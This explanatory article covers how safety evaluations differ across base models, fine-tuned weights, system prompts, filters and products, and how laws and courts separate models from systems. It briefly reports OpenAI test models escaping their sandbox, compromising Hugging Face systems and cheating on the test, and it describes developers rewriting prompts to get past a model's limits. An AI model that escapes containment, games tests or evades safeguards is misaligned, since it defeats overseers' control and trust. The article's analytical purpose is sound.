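# What counts as the AI system in a safety evaluation: base models, fine-tuning, filters and modalities

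## From training to product: the parts a safety test can include

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI product could cause harm or help someone cause it. Testers may send it dangerous requests and count the refusals, give it exam questions in virology, or measure whether volunteers plan a mock attack faster with its help. Developers use the results to decide what to release and with which protections, and policymakers use them to judge how worried to be. Each result applies only to what was tested, and a product can be tested in several forms. The chatbot on a phone, the service that a software firm rents to build its own chatbot, and the file of numbers that both run on can share a name but answer the same question differently.

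### From a file of numbers to a service

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, or weight, that training adjusts, and the weights are stored as a file of numbers. The weights and the architecture needed to run them make up an AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides product development into stages. Their order matters because most stages produce something that a tester could examine.

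Pretraining is the first long stage. A developer collects and cleans an enormous body of text, pictures or sound, sometimes removing material that contains dangerous knowledge, and then trains the network to predict it, adjusting the weights slightly after each wrong prediction. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. A text base model takes a passage and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It won't necessarily answer a question. In exam papers, for example, one question often follows another, so a base model given a question may well write another question.

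Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, but these refusals are unreliable. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested how short opening cues changed the responses of a base model from the openly released Olmo family. Two cues built around the same innocuous word led to harmful responses on 42.4% and 0.2% of the unsafe requests. A third cue made the model refuse safe requests too, including one about stopping a running program. A base model's refusal rate therefore means little without the exact text preceding the reply.

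Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then with rewards and penalties (reinforcement learning), which come from human ratings or, for mathematics and code, from automatic checks. Most developers teach refusal at this stage. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) followed standard practice and added refusal examples amounting to about a tenth of its instruction data. It also needed two tests for nominally the same model, measuring its tendency to complete unsafe prompts before post-training and how often it complied with harmful requests afterwards. A developer can also leave the refusals out to get a helpful-only model, which follows nearly any instruction and is used to measure ability.

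Training need not stop at release. Fine-tuning continues it on new examples, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, so many people train an adapter instead, a small set of extra numbers that works alongside the original ones. In a common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the original weight matrix W stays fixed and training finds two thin matrices, B and A, whose product corrects it:

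W′ = W + BA

If the weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter made of a 4,096 by 8 matrix B and an 8 by 4,096 matrix A holds 65,536, about 0.4% as many. A file that small is easy to share, and a user can attach or remove it quickly. For a tester, the model with the adapter and the model without it are therefore separate objects.

System integration then surrounds the weights with ordinary software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Some of this software is unavoidable. Without a prompt and a rule for picking words from the probabilities, a model is "just an inert file sitting on disk", in the words of *AI as systems not just models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The rest is a matter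 of choice:

- A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the operator of a service places ahead of whatever the user types.
- Filters check inputs or outputs and can block, change or reroute them.
- Tools let the model search the web, run code or send messages. Developers call the software that connects the model to its tools scaffolding.
- Accounts, usage rules and monitoring govern who may use the service and what happens after abuse.

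A system prompt is only text, but it can change a safety score considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a developer's account of its own tests, reports how Claude Fable 5.1, with identical weights, handled the same requests in two settings: on the programming interface with no system prompt, and on the consumer site claude.ai with a near-final version of the site's prompt. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, and additional production safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, were off in both settings. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests in the first setting and 99.53% in the second, so failures fell from about one in 19 to about one in 213. False refusals rose from zero to 0.34%. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failed replies about illegal drugs discouraged their use but still gave procedural detail.

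### Capability, propensity and risk

A refusal rate describes what a model tends to do, not what it can do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities, which are the tasks it would usually succeed at if it tried, from its propensities, which are its behavioural tendencies. A model may know how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so.

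Test scores often mix what a model can do with what it tends to do. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested a model on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language, before fine-tuning it with LoRA adapters. The untuned model refused every one, but an AI judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. It could barely write Hausa, let alone anything dangerous in it, so it would be a mistake to read its refusals as caution. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes an AI system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate. It will probably do worse on a persuasion test, and a careless reader of the score would conclude that it lacked the skill.

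Capability testers deal with this by looking for the best performance they can get. *AI as systems not just models* contains a compact way to write that down. Let S(m) be all the systems that someone could build on a model m, and φ(s) the test score of one such system s. Then the score that a developer reports for the model is roughly

φ_reported(m) ≈ max φ(s), taken over every s in S(m)

Take three systems on one language model: one must answer a mathematics problem at once, another reasons step by step first, and another reasons step by step with a calculator. Their scores will differ, and none of them is the score of the weights alone. The maximum is also only as good as the search for it, so a low score may reflect a lazy tester. (In practice the rules of a test narrow S(m); many mathematics tests forbid the calculator.)

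Propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way in a given situation, so a measurement has to state the model's instructions, its tools and how much pressure it was under. Methods for measuring propensity are newer than those for capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which provides scoring guides for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to Machiavellianism, was published only in October 2026. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model, covers a single propensity, lapses in honesty, and calls this an initial step. Capability scores can't replace propensity measurements, because *PropensityBench* (2025), which put models under pressure while they worked with tools, found that general capability was largely decoupled from safety propensity.

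The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Risk depends on people and circumstances that no test of a model includes, such as who is asking, what they already know and what they could find elsewhere. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of whether a model is capable from tests of whether it is useful to someone with bad intentions, and treats both as proxies for risk. Its example is a January 2024 RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest on planning biological attacks, in which differences in participants' expertise affected their plans more than access to a language model did. Models have improved enormously since then, so that finding may no longer hold, but risk still depends on the user.

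An AI system can cause harm without a malicious user. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that on July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models also obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The incident required both the capability to exploit a previously unknown vulnerability and a propensity to go outside the exercise. It happened in a configuration for internal testing, which an evaluation of a public chatbot would not have covered.

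### One request through five configurations

A request for usable help with a cyberattack on a company could go to any of five things, all built from the same pretraining run.

| Configuration | Refusal training | System prompt | Filters | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | None | None | Developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Helpful-only model | Little or none | Tester's choice | None | Developer and selected testers |
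| Released assistant weights | Yes | User's choice | Only if the user adds them | Anyone who downloads them |
| Programming interface with filters | Yes | Customer's choice | Yes | Customers who build software on it |
| Consumer app | Yes | Developer's | Yes | General public |

The responses that follow are an illustration, reasoned from what each part does. Real products vary.

The base model would probably continue the text as if it came from a web page. It might produce more of the conversation, a news story about a break-in, a refusal, or real instructions, and small changes to the opening would change how likely each one is.

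A helpful-only model would try to answer in full. If its answer was poor, the most likely reason would be that the model could not produce a better one.

Released assistant weights would probably refuse a plain request, because the refusal training is in the weights. But the person has a copy, so they can ask as often as they like, write their own system prompt or fine-tune the refusals away. The developer can't monitor what they do or recall the file.

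If the person used a programming interface with filters, the model would probably refuse the request or a filter would block it. A tester who records only that no harmful answer came back cannot tell whether the model or a filter prevented it, or what would happen if one of them failed. The filter might also block a security engineer with a legitimate reason to ask.

The consumer app would probably refuse as well, perhaps more tactfully and with a lawful alternative, because the developer's own system prompt is now in place. The person could lose their account after repeated attempts. The app differs from the programming interface in more than its extra protection. It may also include web search, file uploads and memory of earlier conversations, and a test without those features doesn't show how safe the app is with them.

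"The model is safe" could therefore be accurate for the app but false for the helpful-only version. Product names do not make clear which version is meant. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. The word "safeguards" is also used inconsistently. In the system card for the previous version, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one passage and "no safeguards" in another, although the model declined most harmful requests on its own. The second phrase makes sense only if refusal training does not count as a safeguard.

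The description of a tested system should also include the test date. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Results from a launch-week test of those blocks therefore don't describe the service after that change.

No single configuration is the right one to test. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises evaluators to access a deployed system as its users do, with its tools and filters in place. In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024) support testing the whole system with the example of a car, where a good test of the model that recognises objects for parking does not show that the car can steer around them. But testing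 only the finished product leaves a gap, which is the subject of *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Evaluators need results from before the safeguards were added to know how much risk would appear if they failed, and results from afterwards to know whether they are good enough.

These results serve different people. A developer about to publish a model's weights needs to know what the model can do after someone removes its refusals. A hospital about to buy a chatbot needs to know how it will respond to patients with its filters and instructions in place. Even a perfect score on the test one of them needs would be nearly useless to the other, so the configuration to test depends on the decision the test will inform.

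## How laws and standards separate an AI model from an AI system

The European Union's AI Act puts different duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models and companies that supply high-risk AI systems. A firm that rents a model and builds a hospital chatbot on it needs to know which duties it has taken on, and that depends on where the model ends and the system begins. The official definitions give little help, partly because they are based on older ones from when "model" meant something else.

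### How "model" changed its meaning

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces most official definitions to one textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The textbook's ideas reached governments through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose AI principles many regulators have borrowed from.

Russell and Norvig describe an agent, which perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators such as motors. An abstract agent function maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action. A concrete agent program implements that function on a physical machine, so the parts add up like this:

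agent = architecture + program

architecture = sensors + actuators + computing device

("Architecture" here means hardware, whereas in a neural network it means the layout of the calculations.) In this scheme, a model is only one part of an agent, and some agents have none. The model is the agent's knowledge of how the world works. The agent uses it to work out what it can't see, such as whether the food in a closed fridge has gone off, or what would happen if it acted. Another part of the program chooses what to do.

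In 2019 the OECD adopted most of this under new names. It called the agent an AI system, made of sensors, operational logic and actuators. The operational logic was essentially the agent function, and a model was still "an actionable representation of all or part of the external environment". But the boundaries of the system were unclear. For example, a program that calculates credit scores has no actuator unless the bank employee who approves the loan counts as one, and the OECD's diagram allowed for human actuators.

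The OECD (2022) then defined "AI model" separately in a framework for classifying AI systems. The text still describes a model as a representation of the environment, but adds that models "interact with real or virtual environments". In the diagram, "AI model" replaces "operational logic". To simplify the framework, the OECD also merged data collection with the data itself, and outcomes with actions.

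Sun and colleagues object that a model can't interact with anything. When an AI plays a video game, the model produces a probability for each move and the surrounding software makes the move. The same distinction matters in safety, where writing a destructive command is different from running it. The merged diagram also has no obvious place for software that processes an input before the model receives it, such as an input filter. The framework did not cover measures to reduce risk, because the OECD had left those to separate work.

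The OECD revised its definition of a system in 2023 and explained the change in a memorandum the following year. By then a model was "a core component of an AI system" that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs. *What is AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, repeats the memorandum's admission that people interpret the word "model" in different ways. The two main interpretations can be written as two kinds of mapping:

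world model: (current state, action) → predicted next state

input-output function: input → output

Some game-playing programs predict the result of each possible move before choosing one. Others learn directly which moves tend to work, a method called model-free reinforcement learning because it needs no world model. The 2024 memorandum still counts what such a program has learned as a model, "in the more general sense of an input-output function". By then, "model" had come to mean roughly what Russell and Norvig called the agent function.

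Sun and colleagues attribute the drift in the meaning of "model" to changes in technology, and the older meaning no longer fits language models. Pretraining makes GPT-3 a model of its training text in the older sense. Fine-tuning then makes it a less accurate model of that text, since the assistant produces less offensive language than the text contained, but nobody calls it less of a model. Sun and colleagues suggest that if the fine-tuned version is a model of anything, it is an imprecise model of the perfect AI assistant. In the newer sense, a base model and its fine-tuned version are equally models.

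### The gap in the EU AI Act

The Act's definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), closely follows the OECD's. Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* reproduces the text, which defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The OECD had also revised its own wording with the draft Act in mind.

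The EU AI Act does not define "AI model" on its own. Article 3(63) defines only a general-purpose AI model, as "an AI model" that shows "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can go into many kinds of product. The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before releasing them on the market. It may therefore exclude a helpful-only version that never leaves the laboratory, even if a tester could learn a lot from that version.

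Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closest to separating models from systems. Models are essential components of AI systems, but "they do not constitute AI systems on their own". They need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. Adding a bare chat window is therefore enough to make a model an AI system, even without a filter, monitoring or account rules. A report that "the system" passed a safety test thus leaves open whether it had any safeguards outside the model.

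The Act regulates models even before anyone builds them into a product. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, describe its special category for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which includes models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Negotiators reportedly chose that figure as a compromise between 10^24 and 10^26. Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice lists filters among the ways to do this, so a company can meet a duty attached to its model by adding something outside the model.

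### A test for each component

Sun and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards to find out how others had distinguished AI models from AI systems. To find papers that discussed definitions, they required a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" to appear within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They had 896 papers after removing duplicates, and kept 37. They also went through more than 80 regulatory, standards, technical and policy documents by hand.

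They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, against 43 for "AI model". The counts include some duplicates, and many of the definitions copy one another, so they reflect what regulators have focused on more than how many distinct ideas exist. The database search was also limited to English. Still, the imbalance fits the Act, which defines "AI system" at length but leaves "AI model" undefined.

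Their own proposal, meant for today's neural networks, is narrower than most. It defines an AI model as "trained parameters and their architecture", where architecture means the exact calculations that use the parameters. An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these with any other parts.

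To decide what belongs to a model, they began with three features from the OECD's 2024 text: a part of the model is a core component for making inferences, its parameters change during training, and those parameters usually stay fixed after deployment. They then reduced these features to two conditions. Something is part of an AI model if it is a component of the system and is made of trained parameters.

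| Part | What it does | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Part of an AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn inputs into outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | No, an input | No | No |
| Retrieval database | Holds documents for the system to look up | Yes, if built into the system | No | No |
| Temperature | Sets how much chance enters the choice of words | No, a setting | No | No |
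| Adapter | Corrects the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filter | Checks inputs or outputs | Yes | Only in a trained filter | In some cases |

Architecture would fail this test, since nobody trains it. Sun and colleagues still count it as part of the model because parameters are useless without instructions for applying them. They list the system prompt as an input in their table, but say in the text that a prompt stored with the service can be a core component of the system. Either way, the prompt is outside the model, so Anthropic's test of Claude Fable 5.1 with and without the claude.ai prompt compared two systems built on one model.

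Temperature shows how much a part outside the model can matter. A language model gives every possible next token a score, z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature, T:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), summed over every token j

Suppose a reply can open with either a refusing word that scores 2 or a complying word that scores 0. The complying word comes up 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, 27% at 2, and 2% at 0.5. The weights are the same in all three cases, so a refusal rate is hard to interpret unless the tester records the temperature.

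Documents that a system looks up while it runs belong to the system, but Sun and colleagues assign training data to the model, because it shaped the parameters. The same medical textbook could therefore fall into either category, depending on whether it was used for retrieval or training. An operator can easily delete it from a retrieval database, but removing its influence from the weights is much harder.

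Developers train adapters separately from the original weights, so a further rule is needed to classify them. Sun and colleagues count trained parts as one model when they work together on a single inference and can't perform it alone. An adapter only corrects a model's weights, so it counts as part of that model. The rule also covers mixture-of-experts networks, which send each piece of input through a few of many specialised sub-networks.

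### Why a trained filter is the hard case

A filter can be as simple as a list of banned words, which has no trained parameters and is therefore only a component of the system. A filter can also be a neural network that a developer has trained to tell harmful text from harmless text. This kind of filter is a component made of trained parameters, so it passes both parts of the test, which is why the table includes "in some cases". However, when discussing the EU Act, Sun and colleagues describe output filters and guardrails as system-level components "rather than parts of the model itself".

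The two statements are consistent if the trained filter is a second model, since a system can contain several. Under the rule about adapters, the filter counts as separate from the chatbot's model because it makes its own classification (harmful or harmless) and could do the same job for a different chatbot. The filter is therefore part of its own AI model, not the chatbot's. The table would be clearer if it specified which model each component belongs to.

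This solution works less well when the filter depends more closely on the main model. A developer can train a small classifier on the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a request. The classifier is useless without the main model, which is a reason to count them as one. But the main model can run without the classifier, and the two produce different outputs, so the rule doesn't clearly decide the case.

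Refusal training is part of the model because it changes the weights, but a filter that blocks exactly the same requests is not. A developer could weaken the refusal training and strengthen the filter without changing much for users of the app, but the weights would then be more dangerous to publish.

Developers' own labels don't follow this distinction either. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has called such documents "system cards" since GPT-4. Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document covers safety filtering in the product. Sun and colleagues argue that bundling a model with other components doesn't change the model, so a company that sells the bundle should keep the duties of a model provider. They also support a proposal by Chin and Holtman that whoever provides a new model should document exactly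 what they consider part of it. That documentation would probably be more useful to readers of a safety result than a perfect general definition.

### Two American approaches

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, shows that a statute can work even if it defines a basic term unclearly. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research service, the law defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The OECD and the EU define an AI system in almost the same way. California therefore treats a model as a kind of system, which Europe does not.

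The confusion causes few problems because the law relies on narrower terms. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces a general range of outputs and can be adapted to many different tasks. It becomes a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations is below the threshold, but another 0.2 × 10^26 of reinforcement learning would take it above.

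To "deploy" a frontier model is to make it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing the weights would count, as would opening a heavily filtered chat service, but giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation would not. None of these three definitions refers to safeguards.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk does mention other software. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". If a customer connected a frontier model to hacking tools and the combination caused enormous losses, an investigator judging the model's contribution would want to know what the tools could have done without it, or with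 a weaker model. A test of the model alone wouldn't provide that information.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration later rescinded, treated an AI model as a component of an information system, which is closer to the European view. NTIA's *Glossary*, from a US government agency, preserves the order's wording. A "dual-use foundation model" was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and could be used in a wide range of settings. It also had to perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. Models met the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" intended to prevent users from accessing the dangerous abilities.

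These approaches call for different evidence. A regulator can decide whether SB 53 covers a model by adding up the computing power used to train it, without a safety test. Computing power is easier to check than danger, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The executive order required a judgement about what a model could do without its safeguards and after easy modifications, so a good safety result from an app with filters would have been little help in making that judgement.

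### AlienChat: a prompt on trial

A Shanghai court is one of the few that have had to say which part of an AI product caused a harm. The case concerned AlienChat, a companionship app that its developers built on another company's language model and launched in 2023. Police detained two of the developers in April 2024. According to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), the app had 116,000 registered users by then, about 24,000 of them paying. In a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users, 3,618 (about 29%) contained obscene material.

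In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit, and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The developers argued that the language model could already write sexual content and that their app merely exposed this ability, but the court looked at how the app was designed. 扬子晚报's newspaper report *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026) summarises the findings. The developers had written and revised system prompts to get past the overseas model's moral limits, and had promoted the app with rankings of popular characters and rewards for the people who wrote them. Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* reports that their review process checked only the characters' background stories, not what users and the chatbot wrote.

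Under Sun and colleagues' test, all of this is outside the model. The case against the developers concerned prompts, promotion and an inadequate check, and did not depend on retraining the weights. Sun and colleagues conclude that their definitions would lead to the same result the court reached.

The definitions show where the developers made their changes, but not whether those changes caused the content. That question was central to the appeal, where the developers maintained that they had only wanted livelier and more emotional conversations. The 29% figure is not enough to settle it, because every sampled chat came from the same app. Running the same user messages through the same model, first with the app's prompts and then with a neutral one, would give better evidence. If the content appeared at similar rates, the developers' argument would be much stronger.

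On December 3, 2026, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court upheld the sentences on appeal but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material. 刘 (2026) reported in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* that prosecutors had charged the pair with dissemination, while the first court convicted them of production. Dissemination suits an app that passes on what somebody else's model writes, while production suits one whose design shapes the writing.

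A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, addressed control more explicitly when it convicted six people who had built a service for sexual chats and images, as 法治日报 reported in *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). The defendants pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users did so within a framework the defendants had built, which gave the defendants substantive control over the output. The judge also said that a generative model is not in itself a criminal tool, but that the defendants had "trained" this one to become one. The acts described include rewriting system prompts, which is not training in the technical sense. The court's reasoning rested on who controlled the output, so the loose use of "trained" did not affect the verdict.

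### What definitions cannot settle

Privacy regulators have also had to deal with the distinction between model and system. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had used personal data to train the underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures and tools for users to exercise their rights, but the company did not say publicly whether it had removed the earlier data. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, the order applied to the system, while part of the complaint concerned the model. The definitions don't resolve what a regulator should do about personal data that nobody can cleanly remove from the weights.

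Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had a product that was easier to divide into parts, an algorithm and a database of numerical faceprints. Authorities could agree that the algorithm was the model and still disagree about what the law allowed. A US settlement restricted access to the database but let the company keep selling the algorithm. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the faceprints as biometric data under their privacy laws, and Clearview can't operate there.

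Sun and colleagues are also unsure whether an agent's tools belong to the system, and whether changing a network's calculations but not its weights creates a new model. Their definitions don't determine how much fine-tuning makes a new model, while EU guidelines use a threshold of computing power for this.

An AI system can keep learning after release and legally remain the same system. *What is AI?* warns that such adaptation can invalidate assurances given at deployment, and that assuring every future version is considerably harder than assuring a system that doesn't change. Its partial remedy is to build automatic tests into the adaptation process, so that a system certified as fair at the start doesn't become biased unnoticed.

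## The dispute over whether safety is a property of the model

Even when definitions separate a model from the system around it, people can disagree about which of the two can be safe. Safety engineers have long applied the word "safe" only to whole systems. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook, says that software by itself cannot be unsafe, because it causes harm only through a machine that moves or a person who acts on what the screen shows. A program that suggests the wrong dose of radiation causes harm only if a physician follows the suggestion. Much AI safety work has nonetheless focused on models, through refusal training, testing before release and proposed limits on training compute. In March 2024 two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that such work could achieve only limited results.

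### The argument from missing context

Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, is mainly about misuse. The argument has five steps:

1. Whether an output causes harm often depends on what someone does with it afterwards.
2. The person asking decides how much of that context the model receives, and can leave out the incriminating part.
3. A model can't act on information it doesn't have, so it has to treat the harmful request and the harmless one alike.
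4. Refusing both blocks legitimate work, and granting both lets the misuse through.
5. Developers therefore cannot prevent misuse through the model alone, and most of the defence has to be somewhere else.

The main example in "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment, as an ordinary work email might. The malicious part is in the attachment or on a linked web page, and the model writing the email isn't given either one. The model therefore can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails unless it refuses to write emails at all.

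Suppose one in 1,000 requests for a persuasive email comes from a phisher, and the requests all look the same. A model that refuses half of them stops half of the phishing, but it also turns away 999 legitimate users for every phisher. Refusing more or fewer requests changes how much phishing gets through, but not that ratio. Better training doesn't help either, because nothing in the text distinguishes phishers from legitimate users.

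Narayanan and Kapoor found the same pattern in biology and propaganda. They thought information on making pathogens was easy to find online, and that the hard parts of a biological attack were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. Most of an attacker's questions would be about synthetic biology in general. A propagandist could have a perfectly truthful model summarise real news stories, then add the misleading frame themselves. Research that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

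None of this requires a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusal training, because the model does not refuse the phisher's requests. Narayanan and Kapoor thought jailbreaks were potentially fixable, but fixing them would not stop the phisher.

They allowed a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them, and memorised copyrighted text is another special case. They also listed intimate images made without consent at first, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture consented. They still consider it worthwhile for developers to refuse all nude images, since that inconveniences users much less than refusing all emails. Step 4 is therefore a claim about how much refusals inconvenience users, which can be true of emails and false of nude images,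 so somebody has to check it for each kind of request.

### Four recommendations

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended putting the main defences against misuse where attackers use a model's output. For example, email scanners and blacklists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

They also wanted evaluators to measure marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. In an earlier collaboration, they had found that the marginal risk of open models was low for automated vulnerability detection and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. The July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment showed that the finding about vulnerability detection is no longer a good guide to current models.

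The other two recommendations concern red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. They argued that asking whether someone can misuse a model is pointless because the answer is always yes. Red teams should instead find out what the best current models let attackers do, so that defenders have time to prepare. For example, a red team might test whether a model can automate an entire attack, from gathering personal details to taking over an account and covering its tracks.

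Finally, they wanted outsiders to lead this work. A developer that finds its model giving a dangerous answer can train the model not to give it and avoid bad press. But if the developer builds a powerful hacking tool around the model and the tool works, it may have no way to fix the problem, and would have to admit to releasing something it knows attackers can use. "It is much better for them to not find out in the first place," they wrote. That prediction was too pessimistic in at least one case, since OpenAI itself ran the test that its models escaped from and disclosed what happened.

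### Replies and later versions

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreed with several of these points but rejected the general rule. Some safety measures make sense in the model, and others in the system or the setting where people use it. Finding the best place takes skill and careful thought, and O'Keefe thought blanket statements ruling out either were unhelpful.

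The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that safety questions "cannot be asked and answered at the levels of models alone", but they qualified this with "with a few exceptions" and denied that aligning models was useless. The two sides differ mostly in where they start. Narayanan and Kapoor presume that a defence against misuse belongs outside the model unless the case is special, while O'Keefe would look at the case before deciding where the defence belongs.

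*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar middle position. The paper, which has Kapoor among its many authors, reports on a meeting of more than 45 specialists and describes a growing recognition that safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model. This view supports the group's case for open models, because people who download a model can build safeguards around it themselves. But the paper also calls the safety of the underlying model "crucial" and strongly recommends that developers consult safety benchmarks when choosing a model.

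Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, with a new emphasis on how an attacker combines tasks. Reading social media profiles, choosing people to contact and writing to them are all ordinary activities, and the plan that turns them into an attack exists only in the attacker's code. They rejected the remedy of giving the model far more information about its user, because it would break the security principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access it needs, and would create a store of personal data that could be stolen. They had also become more pessimistic about refusal training and now considered its brittleness inherent. They still credited it with reducing biased output and slowing down casual attackers.

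By 2026 the dispute had extended to who should have access to powerful models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had given selected organisations a model with strong hacking abilities so that they could secure their software. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that restricting access might help briefly. But they estimated that openly released models were only months behind the best closed ones, and wanted governments to use the time to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids. For biology, they recommended better screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, which helps whether or not the customer used AI.

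### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), of the University of York, approach the dispute from the older tradition of safety engineering. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, they use "upstream" for work on general models before anyone has chosen an application, such as testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and "downstream" for the safety of a particular product in the place where people will use it.

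Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. An engineer could not learn which of these protections to build by testing the robot on its own.

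Downstream analysis starts from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a pump delivering the wrong dose. Engineers trace the hazard back to the human or technical faults that could cause it, and add protections so that no single failure can cause it alone. They often present the result as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment.

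The car industry has a procedure for analysing a component before anyone knows where it will go. In the York group's experience, the procedure is difficult to apply even to an electric motor. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, fit one to the rear axle, or choose another arrangement, and analysing all the possibilities took more work than analysing one real design. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

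Failure rates also differ between the two traditions. Downstream targets can be as low as one unsafe failure in a million operations, while McDermid and colleagues noted that jailbreak tests of AI models reported success rates in the tens of per cent. Claude Fable 5.1's rate on claude.ai, about one failure in 213 harmful requests, is much lower but still thousands of times the engineering target. The comparison is rough, because a failed reply is usually much less serious than a plane crash. The York group observed that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on how the system is used, and upstream frameworks mostly leave that out.

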